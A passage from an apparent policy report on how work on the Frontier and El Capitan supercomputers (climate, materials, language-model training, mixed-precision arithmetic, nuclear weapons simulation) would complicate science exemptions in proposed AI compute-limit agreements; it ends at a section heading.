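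A larger discrepancy comes from the design of the MI250X, which has two separate pieces of silicon in one package. Software treats each piece as a GPU, and many researchers count them that way, so Frontier has either about 37,600 GPUs or about 75,300, depending on the method. The climate modellers discussed below count whole chips, while the AI teams count each half separately. An agreement that limited the number of accelerators would first have to specify which method to use. Figures below are for whole chips unless otherwise noted.

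### A climate model that resolves clouds

SCREAM, the Simple Cloud-Resolving E3SM Atmosphere Model, simulates the whole atmosphere on a grid with cells about 3 kilometres wide. It is part of E3SM, the Energy Department's Earth system model. Most climate models use cells of 25 to 100 kilometres, which are too wide to show individual storm clouds, so they estimate the average effect of clouds with approximations called parameterizations. These are a major source of disagreement between climate forecasts. SCREAM divides the atmosphere into 128 layers, for a total of 7.2 billion grid points. It solves the equations of fluid flow at every point and approximates processes that are still too small to resolve, such as droplet formation.

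E3SM reports that SCREAM simulated 1.26 years of climate per day on 8,192 of Frontier's nodes, using 32,768 accelerators. At this speed, a 40-year simulation takes about a month, whereas it was not feasible on earlier machines. In November 2023, SCREAM won the first Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. The Gordon Bell prizes are the main awards for work on supercomputers.

Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Pulling Clouds into Focus* (2023) describes five years of work by Peter Caldwell's team at Livermore, which wrote its cloud model from scratch for GPUs because most existing climate codes run poorly on them. The new code is in C++ and uses Kokkos, a library that lets the same program run on CPUs and on GPUs from different makers.

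The model's core calculations use double precision (FP64). According to Bertagna and colleagues, weather forecasters often choose single precision, which makes their models about 60% faster, but most climate modellers stay with double precision because their simulations run for so long and have to conserve quantities such as mass and energy.

E3SM reports SCREAM's speed in simulated years, and the share of peak arithmetic speed it reached was probably very low. Bertagna and colleagues measured an earlier version of its fluid-flow code on Summit. One of the most time-consuming parts did 0.69 operations for each byte it moved, or about 5.5 for each FP64 number. A V100 must do about 69 operations per number to keep its FP64 circuits busy, so this part could use at most 8% of their capacity. It reached a little over 60% of the chip's memory speed, or about 5% of its peak arithmetic speed. The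 MI250X can do even more arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so the share on Frontier would have been smaller.

This limits what climate science gains from faster accelerators. Frontier was more than seven times as fast as Summit on HPL, but according to Bertagna's figures it ran SCREAM only 2.9 times as fast, at 458 simulated days per day compared with 159. Communication between nodes also limited the model's speed. With sixteen times as many nodes (8,192 instead of 512), it ran only 7.3 times as fast.

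### A materials calculation near quantum accuracy

The main Gordon Bell Prize of 2023 went to a calculation that used much more of Frontier's arithmetic capacity. Vikram Gavini's group at the University of Michigan wanted to understand dislocations, line-shaped defects in the arrangement of atoms that affect how a metal bends and breaks. Magnesium alloys are light but tend to be brittle, and engineers want to know which added elements could make them less so.

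Quantum mechanics determines how electrons bind the atoms together. The most accurate methods calculate how every electron affects every other, which takes too much computation for more than a small number of atoms. Density functional theory works with the overall density of electrons, which takes less computation. It needs a formula for the electrons' effects on one another, called the exchange-correlation functional, but nobody knows its exact form.

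*Large-Scale Materials Modeling at Quantum Accuracy* (2023) describes how the group combined the two. They took accurate results for small systems, worked backwards to the functional that would produce them, and trained a machine-learning model to reproduce it. They then used the learned functional in a very large density functional calculation. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier search for lightweight flexible alloys wins Gordon Bell Prize* (2023) reports that the system had nearly 75,000 magnesium atoms. It also included scattered yttrium atoms and contained 619,124 electrons.

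The calculation ran on 8,000 nodes, or 32,000 accelerators, at 660 × 10^15 operations per second. University of Michigan (2023) calls this a tenfold improvement on earlier calculations of the kind. The speed was 43.1% of the FP64 peak, although the program did some of its work in lower precision. That percentage implies a peak of about 48 trillion operations per second per accelerator, which is AMD's rating for the ordinary FP64 circuits. The matrix units are twice as fast, so the speed would be about 22% of their peak.

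Much of the work was multiplying dense matrices, which explains the contrast with SCREAM. A year later, a team led by Giuseppe Barca of the University of Melbourne went further with another quantum calculation, which simulated the motion of large biological molecules. insideHPC's *Exascale* (2024) reports that the team used 99.9% of Frontier and reached 1,007 × 10^15 operations per second, or 59% of the attainable FP64 peak.

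### Language models with up to a trillion weights

While these teams ran their simulations, others at Oak Ridge tested whether Frontier could train large language models. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion weights. The team wanted to measure speed and did not train any of the models to completion. The trillion-weight model ran for ten training steps in the main performance test.

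Memory was the first problem. Dash and colleagues multiplied in FP16 and kept the usual master copy of the weights in FP32. With the other values needed for training, this took at least 14 bytes per weight, or 14 trillion bytes for the largest model, but half an MI250X has only 64 billion bytes of memory. They therefore split the model in two ways. They divided each layer's matrices among the eight half-chips in a node (tensor parallelism), and they divided the layers among 64 nodes, each passing its results to the next (pipeline parallelism). One copy of the model occupied 512 half-chips. To train faster, they ran several copies on different text and combined the results (data parallelism), using up to 3,072 half-chips, or 1,536 accelerators.

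The smallest model reached 38.4% of peak FP16 speed, the middle one 36.1% and the largest 32.0%. The two smaller models did more than 180 operations for each byte moved, about 260 times as many as the part of the climate code that Bertagna and colleagues measured on Summit.

Dash and colleagues estimate that training a trillion-weight model properly, on 20 trillion tokens of text, would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the highest thresholds in proposed compute agreements. At the speed they measured, 1,536 accelerators would have needed 20 years. All of Frontier, with 25 times as many chips, would have needed about 10 months if the method had worked equally well at that scale. It probably would not have, because more copies of the model mean more text per training step, and Dash and colleagues warn that training can fail when the steps become too large.

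They also had to convert software that Nvidia and Microsoft had written for Nvidia chips. The network was another handicap, because half-chips in different nodes exchange data much more slowly than those in the same node. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) divided the weights differently so that less data crosses between nodes. In tests with 10 and 20 billion weights on 192 accelerators, two successive changes raised the speed by up to 40.5% and then by another 70.7%, without new chips.

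### ORBIT and its successors

Oak Ridge's Earth scientists soon ran neural networks on much more of Frontier. In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with 113 billion weights to predict the state of the atmosphere. A vision transformer applies the network design behind modern language models to images. Here each image was a map of one variable, such as the temperature or wind at a certain height. The training data were 1.2 million snapshots from ten conventional climate models, spaced six hours apart and covering up to 91 variables. The team then adjusted the network using a reconstruction of the real weather since 1979.

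ORBIT used BF16 and ran on 24,576 accelerators, which Wang and colleagues count as 49,152 GPUs. With 113 billion weights it reached 684 × 10^15 operations per second, and with 10 billion it reached 1,600 × 10^15. These speeds are about 7% and 17% of the accelerators' combined 16-bit peak, based on the per-chip figure from Dash and colleagues.

The forecasts are weaker evidence for large networks than one might conclude from these numbers. On a standard measure of accuracy, a version of ORBIT with only 115 million weights matched other systems at one day and beat a leading conventional weather model by up to 52% at two weeks. Wang and colleagues show that larger versions train faster and that one with 10 billion weights needs fewer than half as many real-weather examples to reach the same score, but they don't show that the 113-billion-weight version forecasts better.

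Two later projects adopted much of ORBIT's approach. In *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to add local detail to coarse climate forecasts, at up to 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second. They report using 32,768 GPUs. If they counted each half of a GPU separately, as before, they used half as much hardware as SCREAM, which ran on 32,768 whole GPUs.

*Global Attention with Linear Complexity for Exascale Generative Data Assimilation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which estimates the current state of the atmosphere from incomplete observations. Forecasters usually do this by running a conventional model many times and correcting the results against measurements. STORM's neural network generates possible states directly, and produced 32,768 of them in 34 seconds on about a twentieth of Frontier. In training, it used every accelerator then available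 on Frontier and reached 6 × 10^18 operations per second, more than four times the machine's HPL speed.

| Run on Frontier | Accelerators | Main number format | Speed | Share of peak in that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM (2023) | 32,768 | FP64 | 1.26 simulated years per day | probably under 5% |
| Magnesium alloy (2023) | 32,000 | FP64 | 660 × 10^15 operations per second | 43% |
| Language model, 1 trillion weights (2023) | 1,536 | FP16 | about 190 × 10^15 | 32% |
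| ORBIT, 113 billion weights (2024) | 24,576 | BF16 | 684 × 10^15 | about 7% |
| ORBIT, 10 billion weights (2024) | 24,576 | BF16 | 1,600 × 10^15 | about 17% |
| STORM (2026) | 37,200 | BF16 | up to 6,000 × 10^15 | about 42% |

### Work that is both AI and science

A science exemption assumes that someone can sort computing into AI and science. ORBIT belongs in both groups. It was a neural network for predicting weather and climate, one of the largest of its kind, and its developers trained it on tens of thousands of accelerators in a number format used for AI. The magnesium calculation also mixes the two, though to a lesser degree, because it is a physical simulation in FP64 built around a machine-learned formula.

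Operation counts don't distinguish training ORBIT from running the magnesium calculation. Wang and colleagues report that one pass through the data took the 113-billion-weight ORBIT 0.8 hours at full scale, and that they trained it for two and a half passes. That comes to two hours and about 5 × 10^21 operations, nearly the same number as two hours of the magnesium calculation would take. Both totals are below 10^22, the lowest proposed threshold, although the magnesium calculation would pass it after a little over four hours.

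A drafter could define the exemption by purpose, which would cover ORBIT and arguably the language-model tests, since a national laboratory ran those tests to learn how to train such models for research. Universities could argue the same for almost any of their AI projects. A definition by method that excluded all training of large neural networks would avoid this problem, but it would put ORBIT and STORM under the limits, although neither can write software or hold a conversation.

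The exemption could instead depend on training data, covering networks trained on maps of temperature and wind, for example, but not those trained on general text and computer code. This rule would better match the concern about advanced AI, but an inspector would have to see the training data, since both kinds of network use the same chips, the same number format and much of the same arithmetic.

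Even a narrow exemption like this could indirectly help AI developers. Xiao Wang, Junqi Yin and Prasanna Balaprakash worked on both ORBIT and the language-model tests. ORBIT's method for dividing a network among thousands of GPUs relies on a general property of matrix multiplication and, according to the paper, applies to transformers of any design. A laboratory could therefore get better at training language models by training an exempt climate model. This may not matter much, because AI companies have effective methods of their own, and Dash and colleagues had started from software that two of those companies wrote.

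### Networks that stand in for simulations

The overlap is growing as scientists replace parts of their simulations with neural networks, called emulators. To make an emulator, they run the original simulation, record its inputs and outputs, and train a network to predict the outputs from the inputs. The network may replace a single component, such as the calculation of how clouds absorb sunlight, while the simulation still solves the rest. The learned functional in the magnesium calculation plays a similar role.

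An emulator can also replace the whole atmosphere model. It takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few minutes or hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Errors carry over from each step to the next, so a network that is very accurate over one step may still drift or become unstable after many.

*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATA, an emulator of SCREAM. Most of the team work at Nvidia and the rest at national laboratories. They had only 17 days of SCREAM output to train on, which would normally be far too little. But each STRATA step covers ten minutes, and even a sound wave travels only about 200 kilometres in that time, so conditions in one region hardly depend on distant regions within a step. The team therefore cut each global snapshot into square tiles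 a few hundred kilometres wide and treated each tile as a separate example. With about 1,500 tiles per snapshot and a snapshot every ten minutes, 17 days yield more than 3 million examples. To simulate the whole planet, STRATA predicts overlapping tiles and blends them where they overlap.

STRATA simulates 48 days of weather per megawatt-hour of electricity, about 60 times as many as SCREAM's 0.78. On 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips, STRATA simulates 741 days per day, compared with 460 for SCREAM on most of Frontier. But STRATA's realistic runs last only 24 hours, and large-scale errors grow during that time. It can't yet do the decades-long simulations that Caldwell's team built SCREAM to run, and other emulators that run stably for decades use much coarser grids.

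Hu and colleagues attribute emulators' efficiency to the kind of arithmetic they use. A conventional atmosphere model is memory-bound, while a transformer multiplies dense matrices in low precision, which is what recent accelerators do best. A laboratory that switched from SCREAM to an emulator would have a computing workload much more like a language model's. It would still have to run SCREAM occasionally to produce training data for the emulator.

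## 2017 to 2025: scientific codes begin to use AI number formats

Nvidia designed the tensor cores of the V100, the 2017 chip in Summit and Sierra, for neural networks. Their theoretical peak speed was 16 times that of the chip's FP64 circuits, so users of the two machines had good reason to ask whether simulations could use them too. A program could not simply switch all its numbers to FP16, because FP16 rounds coarsely and covers a narrow range.

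Numerical analysts have two ways to get high-precision results from low-precision arithmetic. In mixed-precision iterative refinement, the computer finds a rough answer in a low-precision format and then corrects it in a higher-precision one. In emulation, it builds each high-precision multiplication out of several low-precision ones. Bayraktar, Brower and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM with BFloat16 Tensor* that refinement requires changes to the program and usually some mathematical ingenuity, whereas a software library can do the emulation without changes to the program.

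### Refining a rough answer

Refinement is much the older of the two. Carson says that James Wilkinson and his colleagues were using it as early as 1948 for the Automatic Computing Engine, an early British computer, to gain a few extra digits of accuracy. *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) explains that the original method did most of the calculation in the computer's normal precision and one critical step at twice that precision. Later analysts lowered the precision of the other steps to save time, while keeping the final accuracy the same.

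The method solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of known values and x is the list of unknowns. The usual approach is to factor A into two triangular matrices, L and U, which have only zeros above and below the diagonal respectively. The computer can then find the unknowns one at a time. For n equations, factoring takes about (2/3)n^3 operations, but using the factors takes only about 2n^2. Refinement does the expensive part in low precision:

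1. Factor A ≈ LU in a low-precision format such as FP16.
2. Solve LUx = b to get a rough answer, x.
3. Calculate the residual, r = b − Ax, in FP64. This measures how far x is from satisfying the equations.
4. Solve LUd = r to get a correction, d, using the same factors.
5. Replace x with x + d, and go back to step 3 until the residual is small enough.

The correction is also inexact, but an error of 1% in a correction of 1% changes the answer by only 0.01%. Step 3 needs high precision because b and Ax are almost equal, so subtracting them cancels the leading digits and leaves only the last few. With 100,000 equations, factoring takes about 6.7 × 10^14 operations and each round of correction takes about 4 × 10^10, so each round adds less than 0.01% to the arithmetic.

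The equations 3x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 5 have the solution x = 1, y = 2. A computer might solve them by keeping only two significant digits while factoring and many more in the other steps. To eliminate x from the second equation, it subtracts a third of the first, but it stores one-third as 0.33. The coefficient of y becomes 2 − 0.33 = 1.67, which it rounds to 1.7. The right-hand side becomes 5 − 0.33 × 5 = 3.35. The rough answer is therefore y = 3.35 / 1.7 = 1.9706 and x = (5 − 1.9706) / 3 = 1.0098.

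This answer satisfies the first equation, but the left side of the second comes to 4.951, leaving a residual of 0.049. Solving again with the same factors gives a correction of 0.049 / 1.7 = 0.0288 for y and −0.0288 / 3 = −0.0096 for x.

| | x | y | Residual in the second equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough answer | 1.0098 | 1.9706 | 0.049 |
| After one correction | 1.00019 | 1.99942 | 0.00096 |
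| After two corrections | 1.0000038 | 1.9999887 | 0.000019 |

Each round makes the error 51 times smaller. After about nine rounds, the answer would be as accurate as FP64 allows, even though the factors have at most two digits.

### When refinement fails

Whether the corrections converge depends on the matrix's condition number,

κ(A) = ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector, and A⁻¹ is its inverse. The condition number is the largest factor by which solving the equations can magnify a relative error in b. *Accelerating Scientific Computations with Mixed Precision Algorithms* (2008) gives the rule that refinement works as long as κ(A) is smaller than 1/u, where u is the unit roundoff of the lower-precision format.

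With two decimal digits, u is 0.05 and the limit is 20. The matrix in the example has a condition number of 2.6, but the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.01y = 2.01 have a condition number of about 400. Rounded to two digits, 1.01 becomes 1.0, so the left-hand sides are identical and the computer divides by zero.

The limit on the condition number is about 2,000 for FP16 and 17 million for FP32. Physical problems can easily exceed the FP16 limit. A calculation of steady heat flow along a rod, with 100 points between its ends, has a condition number of about 4,000, and doubling the number of points roughly quadruples it. Finer simulations are therefore harder to refine from FP16.

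The generalized minimal residual method (GMRES), a more elaborate way of calculating the correction, relaxes the limit. It uses the rough factors to generate a series of trial directions, then finds the combination that leaves the smallest residual. According to *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025), this removes the main weakness of simple refinement, its sensitivity to the condition number. The solver in *Multistage Mixed Precision Iterative Refinement* (Oktay and Carson, 2021) starts with the fastest method, measures how quickly the corrections shrink, and switches to a slower but more reliable method if progress stalls. In some cases, switching avoids the need to factor the matrix again in higher precision.

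### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP, originally called HPL-AI, is a benchmark based on this method. The computer factors a large matrix, usually in 16 bits, and then refines the answer with GMRES in FP64. Dongarra and Luszczek set a limit of 50 rounds, and the result must pass the same accuracy test as in HPL:

‖Ax − b‖ / [(‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n × 2^-53] < 16

The score is a nominal operation count, (2/3)n^3 + (3/2)n^2, divided by the total time. The time includes the refinement, but the count is the same for any number of refinement rounds.

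The table adds Aurora, an exascale machine with Intel GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory, to El Capitan and Frontier. The HPL and HPL-MxP scores are from the November 2026 lists, as reported in Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade-press article. The HPCG scores, for memory-bound work, are from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). All speeds are in 10^18 operations per second.

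| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP / HPL | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 0.0174 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 0.0056 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 0.0141 |

These machines can solve a suitable set of dense equations to the accuracy HPL requires roughly 8 to 11 times as fast with mixed precision as with FP64 alone. Multiplying a machine's HPL speed by the running time would therefore underestimate the operations in such a run by a factor of 8 to 11. Machines without accelerators can also gain speed from mixed precision. Dongarra and Luszczek note that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with only CPUs, was among the first to pass 10^18 operations per second on HPL-MxP, compared with a little over 0.4 × 10^18 on HPL.

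HPL-MxP's matrices are easier to factor than many real ones. Factoring an ordinary matrix often requires pivoting, which means swapping equations to avoid dividing by a very small number. The benchmark uses matrices that don't need it. When Dongarra and Luszczek tested random matrices, they found that skipping the swaps made the errors at least 100 to 1,000 times larger, and in the worst cases 100,000 times. They also tried not to make the benchmark too easy. Without the low-precision factors, GMRES needed more than 700 iterations on some of the larger matrices, while the limit is 50.

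HPL-MxP also overestimates the performance that AI training can reach. Frontier's score is about 80% of its 16-bit peak, but the training runs of STORM and the trillion-weight language model reached only about 42% and 32%. Training moves data between chips in more complicated patterns, and some of its operations don't use the matrix units.

### Weather forecasts with fewer digits

Some scientists have been able to drop FP64 without any refinement. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many national weather services rely on, uses FP32 for its daily forecasts, according to Bayraktar and colleagues.

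Weather forecasting is a good candidate for FP32 because the measurements used to start a forecast are much less precise than the format. At 288 kelvin, or about 15°C, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.00003 degrees apart, far less than the error of any weather station's thermometer. Going below FP32 is harder because, at the same temperature, neighbouring numbers are 0.25 degrees apart in FP16 and 2 degrees apart in BF16.

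ECMWF's ecTrans library provides a test of how much precision a forecast needs. The centre's model represents the atmosphere both as values on a grid and as a sum of smooth waves around the globe, because each form makes some calculations easier. ecTrans converts between the two, largely by multiplying dense matrices. Converting a map of temperature or wind into waves and back should reproduce the original, so any difference is numerical error.

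Bayraktar and colleagues repeated this conversion 1,000 times in succession with data from an actual simulation. In FP32, the temperature error generally stayed below 0.1 degrees. They also tried TF32, an Nvidia format for AI with the range of FP32 but only the ten mantissa bits of FP16. They report that errors usually grow linearly in FP32 but exponentially in TF32. With linear growth, each conversion adds the same error, so 1,000 conversions add 1,000 times as much. If each conversion instead magnified the existing error by a hypothetical 1%, the error would grow about 21,000-fold. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* left TF32 out of its graphs of wind errors because the errors were so large.

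This was a stress test of one component, and it affected no actual forecasts. But a forecast repeats these conversions many times, and an error that grows exponentially would eventually ruin it. Bayraktar and colleagues also cite earlier work on simulating quantum computers in which FP32 was accurate enough but TF32 introduced a noticeable error.

### Building FP32 from BF16

BF16 has even fewer mantissa bits than TF32, but ecTrans can use it successfully through emulation, which works like long multiplication. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still multiply two six-digit numbers by splitting each into three parts, as in 123,456 = 12 × 10,000 + 34 × 100 + 56. Multiplying each part of one number by each part of the other gives nine small products, which are then shifted and added.

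In the method known as BF16x9, the computer splits each FP32 number a into three BF16 numbers:

a = a₀ + 2^-8 × a₁ + 2^-16 × a₂

A BF16 number has eight significant bits, counting the leading 1 that the format leaves out, so three of them hold 24 bits, the same as FP32. If b is another FP32 number, split in the same way, then

a × b = the sum of 2^(−8(i + j)) × aᵢ × bⱼ, for i and j from 0 to 2

The tensor cores calculate the nine products and add them in FP32. Nvidia's GB200 can multiply matrices 28 times as fast in BF16 as in FP32, so even with nine times as many multiplications, the method could be about three times as fast. Bayraktar and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to three times, and about 40% more operations per watt for large matrices. In tests on random matrices, BF16x9 was usually more accurate than the chip's own FP32 circuits. The library normally uses ordinary FP32 for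 small matrices, because splitting the numbers can take more time than it saves.

The method depends partly on a feature of recent AI chips such as GB200, whose tensor cores can rescale a running total as they add to it. Bayraktar and colleagues estimate that without this feature, the tensor cores could be idle up to 40% of the time while other circuits did the scaling. All of them work at Nvidia, which gains if scientists find its AI circuits useful, but some evidence of the method's speed comes from outside the company. Uchino, Ma and colleagues, most of whom are at Japanese research institutions, found in *Emulation of Complex Matrix Multiplication based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* that BF16x9 was up to 2.5 times as fast as FP32 for multiplying matrices of complex numbers.

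In ecTrans, BF16x9 made the matrix products 2.4 times as fast on 72 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, for a global grid with cells about 1 kilometre wide. The accuracy was as good as with FP32, and at high resolution better. But matrix products had taken only half of the running time. If a fraction p of a program becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p = 0.5 and s = 2.4, this gives a speedup of 1.4, which is what Bayraktar and colleagues measured. Even infinitely fast matrix products would only have doubled the speed of ecTrans, which is just one part of a forecasting model.

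Chemistry gains more, because matrix operations can take up nearly all of the running time. Bayraktar and colleagues tested coupled-cluster theory, a very accurate method of calculating the energy of a molecule's electrons, on groups of water molecules. Emulation made each step of the calculation 7% faster for four molecules and 81% faster for fourteen, and the energies were almost identical to those from ordinary FP32. They also calculated the lowest energy of a chain of 16 quantum spins, getting −17.024189 in FP64 and −17.024183 with emulation. In the emulated calculation, they still used FP64 to make a set of vectors perpendicular to one another, because that step becomes unstable in lower precision.

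### What emulation does to operation counts

Nvidia released BF16x9 in May 2025, according to *Precision Redefined* (Bayraktar, 2025), a talk by the head of the company's mathematical software team. Users turn it on by changing a setting, without rewriting their programs. Bayraktar said Nvidia planned to make emulation the default once it had enough experience with it. A similar option for FP64, based on a method called the Ozaki scheme, was due later in 2025.

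Emulating FP32 arithmetic on BF16 tensor cores weakens the case for a science exemption based on number formats. A weather program could switch from FP32 circuits to BF16 tensor cores without any change to its code, and if emulation became the default, the scientists running it might not know. An inspector who saw heavy use of BF16 could therefore infer little about whether the machine was training a neural network.

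Emulation also increases the number of operations. BF16x9 does nine BF16 multiplications for every FP32 multiplication it replaces, so a simulation with 2 × 10^21 FP32 operations in its matrix products would do 1.8 × 10^22 in BF16. That would exceed the lowest proposed compute threshold, 10^22, although the scientific output would be the same. An agreement could instead count the FP32 operations specified in the program, but an inspector would then have to examine the software, because the chip carries out the larger number.

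### Programs that refinement can't help

Refinement and emulation save time on dense linear algebra, but many scientific programs do little of it. If it takes up 10% of a program's running time, removing it would make the program only 11% faster. El Capitan's HPCG score is about a thousandth of its HPL-MxP score, which gives an idea of how little fast matrix units help when a program spends its time waiting for data.

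Refinement also needs a quick way to check the answer. For a set of equations, the computer can substitute x back in and measure how much the two sides differ. There is no equally simple check for a simulation that has already taken 10,000 time steps. If a sound wave has lost energy to rounding, the program can't recover the correct wave from the final state and may have to run again in higher precision. Some simulations solve a set of equations within each time step, and refinement can help with those, but it doesn't prevent rounding errors in the sums that carry the results from one step to the next.

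Sparse equations, in which most coefficients are zero, are an intermediate case. Dongarra and Luszczek cite HPG-MxP, a mixed-precision benchmark for such equations that has shown speed-ups on large supercomputers. Since these problems are usually memory-bound, most of the benefit probably comes from moving fewer bytes rather than from the matrix units.

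## 2022 to 2026: El Capitan and AI at the nuclear weapons laboratories

El Capitan succeeded Sierra as the main computer for US nuclear weapons simulation, and researchers from all three weapons laboratories use it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) installed it at Livermore in 2024, and it ranked first on the TOP500 that November. It cost $600 million. AMD makes its chips and sells the same model for AI, so El Capitan is also a large AI computer.

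### One memory for two kinds of processor

In Sierra, the CPUs and GPUs had separate memories, and programs had to copy data from one to the other. El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, combines 24 CPU cores and six GPU chiplets in a single package with 128 gigabytes of shared memory. According to *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), an article in Livermore's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*, no earlier supercomputer had used such a chip. Bronis de Supinski, the chief technology officer of Livermore's computing centre, says in the article that separate memories require much more programming. Shared memory probably helps most with old, very large codes, because the parts that still run on the CPU can use the same data as the parts moved to the GPU.

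AMD (2025) gives the chip's peak speed in each number format. The last column of the table shows each speed multiplied by 46,080, the number of chips in El Capitan.

| Format | One MI300A, 10^12 operations per second | El Capitan, 10^18 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary circuits | 61.3 | 2.8 |
| FP64, matrix units | 122.6 | 5.6 |
| FP32, either kind of circuit | 122.6 | 5.6 |
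| TF32, matrix units | 490.3 | 22.6 |
| FP16 or BF16, matrix units | 980.6 | 45.2 |
| FP8 or INT8, matrix units | 1,961.2 | 90.4 |

AMD also lists speeds twice as high for the last three rows, but only for matrices with many zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip.

The MI300A's speed in 16-bit formats is within 1% of that of Nvidia's H200, a leading AI chip of the same generation. Its matrix units are also 1.8 times as fast as the H200's in FP64, so the weapons laboratories got a chip that is unusually good at traditional simulation. Its memory delivers 5.3 trillion bytes per second. At that rate, the climate code that Bertagna and colleagues measured on Summit could use at most 6% of the capacity of the chip's ordinary FP64 circuits.

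El Capitan opened with 44,544 chips and has grown since. A run in November 2025 raised its HPL speed from 1.742 to 1.809 × 10^18 operations per second. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a reference page on the machine, lists 45,056 chips for that run, a count he partly inferred. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) now lists 46,080 chips and a peak power of 36 megawatts. Lockwood gives about 30 megawatts for HPL, which works out to about 60 billion operations per second per watt, compared with 52 billion for Frontier.

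The purchase also helped AMD develop its AI business. In 2019, when the laboratories committed to the company's future chips, its share of the data-centre GPU market "rounded to zero", according to Sandia News' *Stewardship beats spectatorship*. Sandia's simulation codes kept crashing AMD's compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. AMD fixed the faults, at times sending new versions almost every week, and Sandia tested each one. When trial versions of the MI300A arrived in December 2023, Sandia's codes ran on the first day.

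At El Capitan's dedication in January 2025, the heads of AMD and HPE said that what they had learned would directly benefit their AI work. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* reported that AMD's Lisa Su described El Capitan and AI training systems as "basically the same building blocks" in a different configuration. A science exemption covering supercomputer purchases would therefore also cover work that improves commercial AI hardware and software.

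### Open science before the move to a classified network

*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes the machine's first year. The first compute nodes arrived in March 2024, and Livermore accepted the finished system in October. It ran until March 2025 on an unclassified network, where staff could find faults and scientists could run open research.

The acceptance tests already included software for training neural networks, along with the E3SM climate model and programs for cosmology, molecular dynamics and neutron transport. In another early test, Livermore ran Ares, a code that models explosives and laser fusion, on 2,048 El Capitan nodes. It simulated a fluid instability that occurs in implosions, using 97.5 billion cells, and did the work four times as fast as 4,096 Sierra nodes. Each El Capitan node was thus about eight times as productive as a Sierra node.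 Both kinds of node have four accelerators, and the ordinary FP64 circuits in El Capitan's MI300A are also about eight times as fast as those in Sierra's V100.

The best-known open project was a tsunami warning system for the Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the Pacific coast of North America. If the fault slips, the seabed moves and lifts the water above it. Pressure sensors on the seabed can detect the disturbance before the waves reach land. The difficulty is inferring the movement of the whole seabed from a limited number of sensor readings, then predicting the height of the waves at the coast.

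Forecasters could guess a movement, simulate the waves, compare the result with the readings and try again, but this would take far too long. Fortunately, the relationship is close to linear, which means that doubling the movement doubles the readings:

readings = G × seabed movement + measurement error

The matrix G depends on the shape of the seabed and the positions of the sensors, so the team could compute it from wave simulations before any earthquake. When readings arrive, the computer only has to find the movements that best explain them, taking into account how likely each movement was beforehand.

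The team used the full machine for this one-time preparation, according to Jeremy Thomas of Livermore. The University of Texas at Austin, whose researchers led the project, reports that the simulation had 55.5 trillion unknowns and ran on 43,520 of El Capitan's chips (UT Austin, 2025). After the preparation, the team needed only 0.2 seconds to solve for a billion numbers describing the seabed's movement. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize in November 2025. El Capitan had by then been on the classified network for eight months, so the team had presumably finished its large runs before the move.

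If an agreement had exempted El Capitan as an open scientific computer in February 2025, the exemption would have been out of date a month later. The computer still had the same chips, but foreign inspectors would have had little chance of seeing how the chips were being used.

Livermore kept a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for open research. Tuolumne has 4,608 MI300A chips, about a tenth as many as El Capitan, and draws up to 3.6 megawatts. It is faster than Sierra, and scientists use it to study energy, astrophysics and treatments for disease. Two even smaller machines, El Dorado at Sandia and RZAdams at Livermore, also use the MI300A. RZAdams supports research on laser fusion and conventional weapons.

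### What officials say it does for the stockpile

Livermore's officials emphasise that El Capitan can run more simulations in greater detail. Designers using older machines often relied on large sets of one- and two-dimensional simulations. El Capitan lets them run larger sets in two and three dimensions, which gives a better estimate of the uncertainty in each prediction. Rob Neely, who directs weapon simulation at Livermore, said the machine could account for ageing materials, manufacturing imperfections and hostile environments, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*.

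Neely also told *Science & Technology Review* that the United States might need to field a weapon quickly to fill a gap in its deterrent, and that simulation would then be key to "rapidly converging to a viable design". If a government agreed to exempt stockpile simulation because it replaces testing, it would therefore exempt a tool for designing new weapons as well as maintaining existing ones.

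The hardware and the unclassified test runs are well documented. Outsiders can't check how much El Capitan has improved confidence in any particular warhead, because those results are secret. At the dedication, officials expected AI to become a significant part of El Capitan's work, but Bradley Wallin, a deputy director at Livermore, said the laboratory was still exploring AI's full role.

### Predicting fusion ignition

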